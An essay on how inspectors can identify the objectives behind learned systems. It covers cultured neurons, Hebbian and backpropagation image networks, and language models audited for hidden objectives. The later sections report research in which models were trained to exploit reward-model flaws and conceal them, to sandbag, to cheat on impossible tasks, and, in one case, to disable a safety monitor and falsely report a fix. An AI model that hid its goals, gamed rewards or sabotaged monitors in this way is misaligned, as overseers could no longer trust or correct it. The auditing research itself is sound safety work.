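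DishBrain involved a smaller search of the same kind. In one pilot study, Kagan and colleagues used an algorithm to choose among several layouts of the motor regions after each rally, favouring layouts that had produced longer rallies. All later experiments used the layout that the algorithm had chosen most often. The researchers also made the ball signal more detailed over three pilot studies, and performance rose. The final cultures' plasticity rules contained no objective for Pong, but the researchers had already selected the cultures' surroundings partly for success at Pong.

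### Who produced the evidence

Most of this work comes from Cortical Labs, which sells the device. Kagan works for the company and owns shares in it, and he and Kitchen have an interest in related patents. Two of their co-authors on the 2022 paper, who also led the comparison with algorithms, received funding from the company. HotHardware's *A Petri Dish Of Human Brain Neurons* gives the price of a CL1 as $35,000.

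These interests make replication by unconnected groups more valuable, though they don't make the results wrong, and Kagan and colleagues published their data and code. Zhou and colleagues cite papers from other groups, including Robbins and colleagues' *Goal-directed learning in cortical organoids* (2026), but at least three of its authors have also published with Kagan.

### What an inspector can see in a living culture

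The DishBrain chip can record from 1,024 electrodes at once, or about one for every thousand cells. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the CL1 has 60 usable electrodes for about 800,000 cells, or about one for every 13,000. The electrodes therefore cannot record most cells individually.

The electrodes detect spikes from outside the cells and can't measure the strength of the synapses between them. Khajehnejad and colleagues report that the opaque chips limited their study of how the cultures learned. Researchers can estimate connections from correlations in firing, but these estimates can be wrong. For example, Kagan and colleagues found that activity in the sensory and motor regions was more strongly correlated during play than at rest. Cultures received pulses during play but not at rest, so pulses that affected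 both regions could have raised the correlation without changing any synapse.

An inspector has much better access to the surroundings, because the program contains the exact encoding, feedback and scoring rules, and the inspector can change any of them. For example, they could reverse the paddle's controls during a session, much as Li and colleagues reversed the signals in PaN's six-action task.

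Such tests have to be done within a limited time. PerfScience's *Inside the Cortical Labs CL1* says that the device can keep a culture alive for up to six months, and the cells keep changing during that period even without a task. After a culture dies, only its recordings remain, and like Darwin VII's recordings, they can't replace new trials. A new culture on the same chip design would have different connections.

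## Image networks trained by Hebbian competition and by backpropagation

Researchers can read every weight in a simulated network, but they can't measure the synapses in one of Cortical Labs' cultures. They can also give the same task to simulated networks that learn by local rules and to ones that learn by backpropagation. A common choice is classifying the images in CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, where guessing gives 10% accuracy.

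### SoftHebb

In 2023, Journé and colleagues published SoftHebb, a Hebbian method for networks with several layers. The units in each layer compete through softmax, so a unit with a larger share of the response learns more. In the rule's basic form, each weight w then changes by

s·p·(x − u·w)

where s is the step size, x the input on that connection, u the unit's total weighted input and p its share. The bracket is the one in Oja's rule.

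In the Hebbian network, no signal travels back from later layers, so a layer can't adjust its features to suit the next one. Labels are used only at the end, where gradient training on labelled images sets the weights of a linear readout. The readout scores each class with its own weighted sum of the last layer's outputs.

With up to five hidden layers, SoftHebb reached 99.4% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 80.3% on CIFAR-10 and 76.2% on STL-10, all of which have ten classes. It reached only 27.3% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Loverich (2026) reports in *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* that these results came from training the layers one after another, and that training them all at once gave similar accuracies.

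### Local rules on top of fixed filters

*Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (Fatan Serj, Parraga and Otazu, 2026) compares local learning with backpropagation in networks of about the same size. The local-learning system extends VisNet, an older model of the brain's visual pathway. Fixed filters first pick out colour contrasts and stripes of different widths and orientations. Four competitive layers, a side branch and an associative memory then learn by local rules, and a linear readout classifies the image.

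| System | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| All learnable features left at random starting weights | 61.4% | 29.7% |
| Full system after local learning | 80.1% | 47.6% |
| Same system with the readout's gradient allowed into the features | 83.4% | 51.8% |
| Convolutional network trained by backpropagation | 85.8% | 55.1% |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes. The convolutional network, which applies the same learned filters at every position in an image, had about 1.2 million weights, as many as the VisNet system. Each figure is an average over 14 random seeds.

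Local learning therefore added 18.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, about 27% of the system's accuracy above chance. The untrained architecture supplied the rest. The untrained baseline may also understate what the fixed filters can do, because their outputs passed through layers of random weights before reaching the readout. Attaching a readout directly to the filters would be a useful control.

Comparison with the matched network also makes the accuracy lost through local learning look small. Fatan Serj and colleagues note that a well-tuned network with about nine times as many weights, also trained on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images, reaches 93–95% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

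They then removed one component at a time. Removing anti-Hebbian decorrelation, which discourages units from responding together, caused the largest drop, 5.5 points. Removing the "free-energy" rule caused a drop of 4.2 points, and removing the associative memory caused a drop of 3.2. Despite its name, the free-energy rule is Oja's rule for several units with an added decay.

Another experiment in the same study casts doubt on the ranking. When Fatan Serj and colleagues built the system up step by step, adding anti-Hebbian decorrelation and the free-energy rule together raised accuracy only from 79.0% to 79.4%. Removing the same pair from the full system lowered accuracy by 8.5 points, to 71.6%. Both results can be right only if the remaining components, including the side branch, sharply reduce accuracy when the pair is missing. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the importance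 of anti-Hebbian decorrelation is less certain than the gain from local learning as a whole.

### Labels in every layer

Loverich's network uses labels throughout. Each unit in each learned layer belongs to a class, such as "cat" or "truck", from the start. Within each class, the units with the largest outputs stay active and the rest become inactive. The network adds up the average squared activity of each class's units over all layers and picks the class with the highest score.

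Learning depends on the gap between the score S of the correct class and the score R of the best wrong one:

gap = (S − R)/(S + R)

On CIFAR-10, the network learns nothing from an image if the gap is at least 0.05. For instance, scores of 6 and 5 give a gap of 0.09, so the weights don't change. Scores of 5.2 and 5 give a gap of only 0.02, so the network learns even though its answer is still right. The units of the correct class then follow a Hebbian rule, while those of the highest-scoring wrong class follow the same rule with its sign reversed. A shrinking term like Oja's limits the size of the weights.

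The network has an explicit objective, because the designer specified the gap and built training to widen it. However, training sends no error backwards through the layers, and Loverich does not claim that the rule follows the gradient of any loss. The network averaged 80.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10 over four runs. It had 55.7 million weights, about 46 times as many as the VisNet system, and Loverich did not train a backpropagation network of the same size for comparison.

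Loverich also cites a method from 2025, Self-Contrastive Forward-Forward, which trains each layer in turn on pairs of unlabelled images. The four methods without backpropagation through the layers score almost the same, although they use labels very differently:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Where labels enter |
|---|---|---|
| SoftHebb (2023) | 80.3% | Readout |
| Self-Contrastive Forward-Forward (2025) | 80.75% | Readout |
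| VisNet with local plasticity (2026) | 80.1% | Readout and choice of settings |
| Supervised Hebbian Class Networks (2026) | 80.69% | Every learned layer |
| Backpropagation network matched to VisNet | 85.8% | Every layer |

Only the last row and the VisNet row come from a controlled comparison. The other networks differ in size, image preparation and length of training, so the small differences between their results mean little.

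### What a labelled readout does to the claim of no objective

SoftHebb and VisNet learn features without labels, but a readout trained with an explicit loss assigns categories such as "cat" to images. A second readout trained on the same frozen features could separate animals from vehicles instead, which would change the system's behaviour without changing any feature. An inspector who wants to explain why such a system labels a picture "cat" therefore has to examine the readout's objective, even if the learning rule for the features has none.

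To keep this objective from influencing the features, Fatan Serj and colleagues blocked the readout's gradient at the last layer and checked at the start of each run that none got through. They also trained a new readout from scratch on the finished features, and it scored 79.8%, close to the original 80.1%. A third check, meant to confirm that labels don't reach the features indirectly, is weaker than they suggest. Accuracy was 10.2% with a random, untrained readout, but such a readout would score near 10% on almost any features, including features trained directly on labels.

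Labels also influenced the VisNet system through design choices, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers chose the batch size, the number of memory slots and the combination of rules by their effect on classification accuracy. For the smaller version of the system, they added components one at a time and kept those that helped. This selection applied an objective from outside the network, as did the search through encodings for cultured neurons, and inspecting the update rules would not reveal it.

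Backpropagation, which is not a local rule, can also train a network without labels. SimCLR, which Fatan Serj and colleagues use as a reference, does this with a loss that compares altered copies of the same image. The loss is an explicit objective, but SimCLR needs labels only for the readout. They give its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 91.2%, with a network about 20 times the size of theirs.

### Prototypes and differences

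Competition and gradient training can produce quite different features from the same images. Suppose two three-pixel images, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), share a bright background pixel and differ in the other two. Two competing units that each win one image end up with weights of (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which are prototypes that each look like an image.

Gradient descent can also train a single unit, starting with weights of zero, to output 1 for the first image and −1 for the second. Each step adds the image multiplied by the error to the weights. The error is positive for the first image and negative for the second, so the background pixel cancels out and the weights settle at (0, 1, −1). These weights resemble neither image, but they pick out only the pixels that distinguish the two.

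Competitive learning and gradient training both produce weights that are sums of past inputs. In competitive learning, inputs are never subtracted, so Kohonen's prototypes can be traced back to them as averages. In gradient training, inputs can also be subtracted. An inspector can therefore see from a prototype what the images that a unit won had in common, including details irrelevant to the class, and from gradient-trained weights what the unit uses to distinguish the classes.

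This contrast is clearest for a single layer of simple units. Anti-Hebbian terms also give some inputs a negative effect, and Loverich's rule subtracts activity products for the best wrong class. Such networks can have weights that don't resemble typical inputs, even though every update is local.

Weights in deeper layers are harder to interpret under either kind of training. A first-layer filter has one weight for each pixel in a patch, so it can be displayed as a small picture. A second-layer filter has one weight for each first-layer unit, so its prototype is a typical pattern of activity in those units, and an inspector has to work out which images produce that pattern. In the VisNet system, even the first-layer filters would be misleading as evidence of learning, because the designers chose their striped patterns.

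### Measurements beyond pictures of filters

Loverich measured how accurately each layer's class scores classify images on their own. On CIFAR-10, the first layer was right 11.19% of the time, the second 32.56% and the third 72.01%. An inspector who treated the first layer's "cat" units as cat detectors would therefore be badly misled. The first layer may still carry information about cats, because the later layers work from its outputs. A trained readout on each layer would measure that information better.

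Fatan Serj and colleagues tested whether images of the same class have similar features. They averaged the features of each class's training images and assigned every new image to the class with the nearest average. This gave 78.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, only 1.8 points below the linear readout. Each class therefore has something like a prototype in the network's final layer, although individual units need not be prototypes.

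Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints*, measured how compactly networks represent their inputs. They trained networks to classify video clips from features that other models had extracted from the sound and images. After training, they froze each network and attached a noisy layer that had to predict the class while passing on as little information as possible. For the same amount of information about the class, the Hebbian networks generally retained less information about the input than networks trained by backpropagation with equally few connections.

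The learning rule may not be the whole reason, because Inoue and colleagues restricted their Hebbian networks to weights of zero or above, and shallow backpropagation networks with the same restriction reached a similar range. The test also adds a layer trained on labels using gradients, so it measures what that layer can extract from the network.

None of these measurements shows whether a person can understand the features. A network could sort images well and store little excess information even if every unit responded to a mixture that nobody can describe. A direct test would show people a unit's weights, or the images that activate it most, and ask them to predict its response to new images. Neither the VisNet study nor Loverich's reports such a test. The VisNet study also has no pictures of learned features, a limitation that Fatan Serj and colleagues list.

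### Identifying the rule from a training record

An inspector can't always tell from a network's final weights how it learned. For example, a unit trained by Oja's rule can end up with the same weights as one trained by gradient descent to reconstruct its inputs.

In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) trained 1,056 networks on image and speech tasks, using ten architectures and four learning rules. Two of the rules, SGDM and Adam, were common forms of backpropagation. The third, feedback alignment, sends errors backwards through random connections. The fourth, information alignment, lets those backward connections learn, partly by Hebbian updates.

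They saved each network 21 times during training. For each layer, they calculated summary statistics of the weights, the activity, and how strongly the layer's outputs responded to changes in its inputs. They then trained simple classifiers to identify the learning rule from these statistics, without information about the architecture or the task. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best classifier, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, hardly ever confused the rules. Most of the classifiers' errors were between SGDM and Adam, which follow the same gradients but scale their steps differently.

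Each example was a single layer, and the networks had about 20 layers on average. Layers from one network could therefore appear in both the training and test examples, which would make the test easier. But the random forest did almost as well on architectures it had never seen, so recognising individual networks can't be the main reason for its accuracy. It did worse on some unfamiliar tasks, especially when it was trained on supervised tasks and tested on SimCLR, or trained on deep networks and tested on shallow ones.

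Differences in settings could also have helped. On CIFAR-10, for example, the penalty on large weights was ten million times weaker for information alignment than for the other rules, so the weight statistics might reflect this penalty as well as the rule.

A few measurements spread across training were more useful than the same number taken close together. Classifiers trained on one third of the record did worse on the other thirds, so an inspector who has only the end of training can't rely on signs learned from the beginning. Even modest measurement noise made the weights much less informative, but it had little effect on activity from a few hundred units. This is encouraging for work on living tissue, where experimenters can record activity far more easily than synaptic strength.

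Nayebi and colleagues didn't test whether a single snapshot of a trained network is enough to tell the learning rules apart. They also left out purely Hebbian networks, because plain Hebbian learning lacks a stabiliser and fails to train networks like theirs. All four of their rules reduce an explicit loss, so the results show that an inspector can distinguish several ways of pursuing an objective, but they don't show that an inspector can tell from a record whether there was an objective.

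*Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) uses brain-machine interfaces to tell learning rules apart, because the experimenter decides how recorded neurons move a cursor and therefore knows that part of the circuit. A network that learns from errors has to send them back through its own estimate of the connection from neurons to cursor, whereas one that learns only from rewards needs no estimate. The two kinds of learning should therefore change activity differently between early and late trials. In simulations of a simple network, comparing the predicted changes with the observed change identified the right kind of learning, provided that the estimate differed enough from the true connection.

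### Gradient training that looks Hebbian

*Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning* (2025) examines how gradient training can come to resemble Hebbian learning. A short calculation shows how this can happen with weight decay, a common addition to gradient training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step.

For one unit with weights w and inputs x, the loss changes the weights in proportion to δ·x. Here δ is how fast the loss would fall if the unit's total input y = w·x rose. The decay changes them by −λ·w, where λ is a small constant. When training has settled, the two changes cancel on average:

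average of δ·x = λ·w

Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives

average of δ·y = λ·(w·w)

The right-hand side is positive unless every weight is zero. So δ tends to have the same sign as y, and the change due to the loss, δ·x, tends to point the same way as the Hebbian change, y·x. Without decay, λ and the average are both zero.

Suppose the input is always 1, the target is 1 and λ is 0.1. The weight settles at about 0.909, slightly short of the target because of the decay. The loss then pushes the weight up by 0.091 per unit of step size, exactly a tenth of the Hebbian product, 0.909. An inspector who saw only this stage could describe the unit as a Hebbian learner with decay and would predict its weight correctly.

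The agreement holds only on average. If half the examples have a target of 1.5 and half have 0.5, the weight settles at the same value, but the loss pushes it up by 0.591 on the first kind and down by 0.409 on the second, which is an anti-Hebbian change. To see this, an inspector would need the changes caused by individual examples, which weights saved every few thousand steps would not show.

Late in training with weight decay, gradient training can also strengthen connections between units that are active together, so finding this pattern is weaker evidence of Hebbian learning. The results from Nayebi and colleagues' classifiers don't show whether the two can be told apart, because their networks included some with penalties on large weights but none trained by Hebbian learning.

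Looking at earlier stages helps in some cases. If the unit in the example starts with a weight of 2, the loss pushes the weight down while the positive Hebbian product pushes it up. If it starts at 0.5, both push it up from the beginning.

Changing the target distinguishes the two more reliably. If the experimenter switches the target from 1 to −1 after the weight has settled, the input and output are at first unchanged, so a Hebbian rule leaves the weight where it is. The gradient-trained unit now has an error of −1.909, and its weight starts to fall. This test requires access to whatever supplies the target, and an inspector who doubts that there is a target must first find a candidate.

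## A language model audited for a hidden objective

A language model's developers write down an objective for each stage of training, so an inspector doesn't have to search for a candidate. But a network can do well on its explicit objective during training and still have a different learned goal, meaning the outcome its behaviour is actually directed towards. Researchers have tested how well auditors can find such a goal by planting one in a model and challenging people who don't know what it is to identify it.

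### What the training losses specify

A language model usually goes through two main kinds of training. It first learns to predict text. At every position it gives each possible next word a probability. Its loss is the surprise, in the sense used for DishBrain, of the word that came next, so the loss is high when the model gave that word a low probability. If a sentence in the training text continues one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the model gives exactly those probabilities. The loss therefore specifies the best prediction for text like the training text, but not how to treat someone who asks a question, since the text contains both good and bad answers.

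Developers then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to produce answers that earn a higher reward. In the common version based on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer higher. The reward model only approximates people's preferences. Suppose it scores an answer at 2.0 and the same answer with an irrelevant film recommendation at 2.3. Training then favours the recommendation, which raises the language model's score on its explicit objective but isn't what the designers wanted.

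The reward also applies only to the answers, and different learned goals can produce the same answer. When the most helpful answer also scores highest, a model that aims to help gets the same reward as a model that aims for a high score. With Oja's rule, an inspector who knows the objective and the inputs can predict the final weights, but a large network can reach nearly the same loss with many different sets of weights, so the loss and the data don't determine its behaviour in new situations.

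### One reward, several learned goals

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

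At least three goals fit the training reward equally well: reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right. Moving the coin ruled out the first goal. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to distinguish between the other two. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "move right" described its behaviour best.

The agent's network also included a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. An inspector who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

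An agent that ignores the coin can still run into it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, only 3.63 points more than the 55.50% of a baseline agent. The standard agent may have gained those points just by being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent learned to go for the coin much more reliably when they placed it at random in only 2% of the training levels. An agent that ignores the coin but hits it by accident in 55.5% of those levels, and otherwise plays perfectly, gets an average reward of about 9.91 instead of 10. A large difference in the learned goal can therefore change the training reward by less than 1%, which someone monitoring only the average reward could easily miss. The range of coin positions in training matters too. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained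 with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level coped with coins placed anywhere.

Every path ends somewhere, so an agent's endpoint alone doesn't justify calling it a goal. Langosco and colleagues proposed comparing two explanations of the agent's path, one in which it pursues an unknown goal and one in which it follows fixed responses without a goal. On a small grid, this comparison gave a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed for an agent that reliably went to a goal's old position, and about 7% for one that got stuck after starting from a new square. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, and nobody can list all the possible goals of a language model.

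The CoinRun agent scored poorly on a correct reward once the coin moved, whereas the model in the film example scores well on a flawed one. An auditor who looks only for low rewards would find failures like the CoinRun agent's but miss failures like the film example's.

### How researchers planted an objective

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide that it does so. They used the model in an auditing game, in which some researchers plant a problem and others look for it without knowing what it is. Three of the four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

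Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights are publicly available. Like the original, it had three stages:

1. The model learned to predict synthetic documents that described 52 biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to answers with film recommendations, for example, or with unnecessary decimal places.
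2. The model then learned to act on the biases. Marks and colleagues did this with example answers and reinforcement learning. The replication used a simpler method that makes better answers more probable relative to worse ones. An answer's score was the number of biases that were relevant to the question and that the answer exploited.
3. Finally, an automated questioner tried to make the model reveal its objective, and training favoured answers that hid it over answers that revealed it.

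Hiding the objective also helps the model pursue it, because one of the 52 biases is that reward models give extremely low scores to answers in which a model admits that flaws in training may affect model behaviour.

The researchers excluded five biases from the second stage to test whether the model had learned a general goal or just a list of habits. The model exploited those five more often after that stage than before it. This supports a general goal but isn't conclusive, because the model had read about all five in the documents, and the second stage might have strengthened a tendency to do whatever the documents described.

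### Questions, sampling and self-reports

The simplest method is to ask the model. Before the concealment training, the automated questioner often got the model to mention the biases. Afterwards, the model almost never mentioned them, even when the questioner had been told the objective or could write the beginning of the model's answer.

Neither a denial nor a confession from a model is good evidence of whether it has a hidden objective. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes/no questions about hidden objectives and training to the replicated model and to ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, and both gave unreliable reports about themselves. A lie detector calibrated on such reports could fail even if its method is sound, because the model may be unable to describe its own objective correctly.

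Auditors can also ask for text that the concealment training didn't cover. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In third-person sampling, it continues a description of an assistant that behaves strangely. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, in the original game, user persona sampling revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples and third-person sampling did so in 11.4%. If the samples are independent, an auditor has about a 70% chance of getting at least one revealing sample in 100 attempts with the first method and about a 91% chance in 20 attempts with the second, but still has to recognise it among the others.

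Both methods worked on the replicated model before its concealment training and essentially failed afterwards. This kind of sampling thus exposed the planted objective in one model but not in another with nearly the same objective, so one success is weak evidence that the method will work on other models.

### Sparse autoencoders

Some auditors examine a model's internal activity instead of its answers. Single units are hard to interpret because each may respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activity as a combination of features, each of which is a direction in the space of possible activity patterns. In a common version, it learns by reducing

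loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature strengths

The constant λ sets how strongly training penalises the use of features. Suppose the activity of two units is (3, 3). The autoencoder could describe it with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), each at strength 3, for a total of 6, or with the single feature (0.71, 0.71) at a strength of about 4.2. Both reconstructions are almost exact, so the penalty favours the single feature. After training on many activity patterns, most features are zero for any one input.

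The loss contains no term for meaning, so someone has to interpret each feature by looking at the text on which it is most active and giving the feature a label, much as people label the units of a Kohonen map. The label can be wrong or too narrow.

Sheshadri and colleagues measured how active an existing autoencoder's features were at the start of the assistant's turn. They added up each feature's activity over the prompts from the second training stage and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One was active where the model recommended films, added decimal places or exploited other biases, and also on the documents from the first stage. This suggests that the model had linked these habits to the descriptions of reward models.

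In the original Llama model, however, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and to text about machine learning. An auditor who read only its usual label might have ignored it. The researchers already knew the objective when they noticed the feature, and they say they can't tell whether it would have helped an auditing team. A stronger test would suppress the feature and measure whether the model exploits the biases less often.

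### Searching the training data

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes language model agents that play the same game as the human teams. An agent can repeat the game from the same starting point, which a person who has learned the answer can't do. The agent could chat with the audited model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools, which examine the model's internal activity. It found the objective in 13% of runs. The success rate rose to 42% when another process combined the findings of many runs.

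The combined rate is about what four independent runs would achieve if someone could always pick out a correct answer. Anthropic found that the agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses in single runs. Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game, so it may succeed less often on other models.

Interpretability tools and data search mattered most for winning. A feature can suggest what to search for, and a document can show what a feature responds to. With Kohonen's map, an inspector can use the training record to replay the learning and trace a prototype to its inputs. The language model's training data helped more directly because it included documents that described the objective.

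### What depends on the planting

The original game shows that auditors can identify an unfamiliar learned goal in a model trained to hide it, but not how often they would succeed with a goal that nobody planted.

Some features of the game made the task easier. The model had been trained on documents about its hidden objective, whereas a goal that develops by accident may have no such documents in the training data. The autoencoder in the original game had been trained on those documents too, unlike the one in the replication. Sheshadri and colleagues add in AuditBench that training for one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, while an accidental goal might leave more diffuse traces.

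The designers made the audit harder by training the model to resist questioning. A model with an accidental goal might reveal it when asked.

The planted objective was also explicit. In the replication, the score counted exploited biases, so an auditor with the training code could have read the goal there. In CoinRun, an auditor reading the code would have found a reward for reaching the coin, but the agent pursued something else. The auditing game therefore tests whether people can recover a written objective that is withheld from them, which is a different problem from finding a goal that nobody specified.

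### Fifty-six models and many tools

AuditBench extends the test to 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations and a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or synthetic documents, then used one of two methods to discourage the model from confessing. They trained one model for each combination, 56 in total. An automated investigator had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. It could make up to ten guesses per attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right. This standard is generous, because an auditor with ten suspicions still has to find out which is correct.

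| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced openings with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools combined sampling methods with a helper model and needed no access to the model's internal activity. Without the helper model, the sampling methods did no better than ordinary chat. One reason is that the investigator did not use text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

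Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in particular cases. One set of models was sceptical of specific AI regulations. In the version trained on documents and with the weaker concealment training, the investigator found this scepticism once in 16 attempts by chat alone and eight times with an autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. It succeeded 15 times with each of two of the helper-model tools. For a model that faked solutions to impossible programming problems, the autoencoder found features for competitive programming, but the investigator didn't form the right hypothesis from this evidence. It asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour.

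How the models were trained affected success about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents and then on examples of concealment, and 22.2% for models trained on example conversations and then penalised for confessing. An auditor seldom knows which of these groups a real model with a hidden goal would resemble.

An audit can also fail because there is little to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the benchmark's models. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model. The main experiments covered seven models.

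### Checking for a known kind of problem

Auditors did better when they knew what kind of problem to look for and the models didn't hide it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. When someone asked one of the saboteurs to fix a crashing safety monitor, it made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that it had fixed the problem. A human auditor working with an automated one classified all five models correctly within two hours.

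Working alone, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had found incriminating transcripts for the other two, but it left them out of its summary, and they didn't raise the average scores above those of the harmless models. If 1% of transcripts score 8 instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.06. The human auditor succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Averaging over many runs also hid important results from a few runs of the PaN networks.

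Concealment and decoys make auditing much harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game with five models, some trained to hide their abilities and others harmless but odd. Auditors classified only one model correctly at first, and two after they could train the models themselves.

Scores from automated audits also depend on the auditor. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a widely applicable tool in which one model invents situations to test another and a judge scores the result. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used it to measure how often coding agents cheat on impossible tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pairing of auditor and target. Giving it records of the target's performance on a related test raised the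 average from 1.7 to 6.1 for another pairing.

Most of the rise also appeared when the auditor received only a short description of the related test, without the records. The description probably helped the auditor choose situations more likely to provoke cheating. A low score can therefore mean that the auditor didn't try a situation in which the target would readily cheat.

Reading the reasoning a model writes before answering may also become less informative, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

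### Why agreement with the loss proves little

Auditors can compare a model's behaviour with a known loss. For example, they can score the model's answers with its reward model, then ask people to judge the same answers. If answers with film recommendations score higher but people don't rate them higher, the auditors have found a flaw in the reward model that training could have taught the model to exploit. Someone inspecting Der and Martius's robots has no such score to use.

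The comparison rules out goals better than it identifies them. If a CoinRun agent passes the coin when nothing blocks its way, it is evidently not pursuing the coin. But an agent that reaches the coin in every training level might be pursuing the coin, the wall, the right-hand side or anything else that coincides with them there. Running more levels of the same kind would not help the auditor tell which.

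To narrow the possibilities, an auditor has to think of another goal and create a situation in which that goal would lead to different behaviour, as Langosco and colleagues did with the permeable wall. They could not have got the idea of testing the wall from the reward function, which depends only on the coin.

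## What an inspector can ask for when no objective is stated

People who audit a language model can compare its behaviour with a loss that its developers wrote down. A product that learns by a local rule may have no such loss, in which case an inspector has to ask its makers for something else. Neuroscientists who have debated what would count as explaining a trained network tend to assume that somebody can name an objective. The European law that requires the makers of some AI systems to document how they work tends to rest on the same assumption.

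### Explaining a network by its recipe

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can tell from them how it distinguishes a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, conclude that researchers currently understand such networks best through the objective, the learning rule and the architecture (the layout of units and connections). They expect the same of brains, and urge neuroscientists to study how brains learn rather than the resulting connections.

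Lillicrap and Kording's main argument is about compression, meaning whether a skill can be reduced to a short list of rules. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similarly short list for the board game Go, where any small set of rules leaves out much of what a strong player needs. Lillicrap and Kording think recognising everyday objects is more like Go because it depends on many unrelated facts. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, but no general principle implies either fact. They also cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, which could not easily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers.

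This is a good reason to doubt that a short description could replace such a network, but an inspector rarely needs a replacement. To find out whether a network recognises trucks by the road behind them, the inspector needs an account of only one part of its processing, which may be short even if a full list of what the network has learned would be very long. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may eventually find a compact language for describing trained networks.

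### Explaining a network by its parts

Other researchers trace mechanisms, working out which parts of a trained network carry out which steps of a computation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate a language model's internal operations far more completely than a brain's. It also calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results but little agreement on an overall framework.

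The same review discusses grokking, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then suddenly starts to answer new ones correctly. The network's internal complexity typically falls at the same time.

Grokking shows that a network can fit its training data in different ways under the same objective, learning rule and architecture, so an inspector can't identify the method from those alone. For example, a network might learn to add hours on a 12-hour clock by training on 100 of the 144 possible sums. It could store the 100 answers, or it could do the equivalent of turning a clock hand by one amount and then by the other. Either method gives a perfect score on the training sums, but only turning the hand works for the remaining 44, so an inspector could find out which method the network uses by testing it on those. Tracing the mechanism becomes more valuable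 when there are too many cases to test.

Some large networks also have short descriptions. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) includes a simulated network of 5,000 linear units whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions. The units could have up to 25 million connections, but a table of 36 numbers is enough to describe how activity in those six dimensions develops, apart from noise. The modellers built this simplicity in, so the example doesn't show how common it is.

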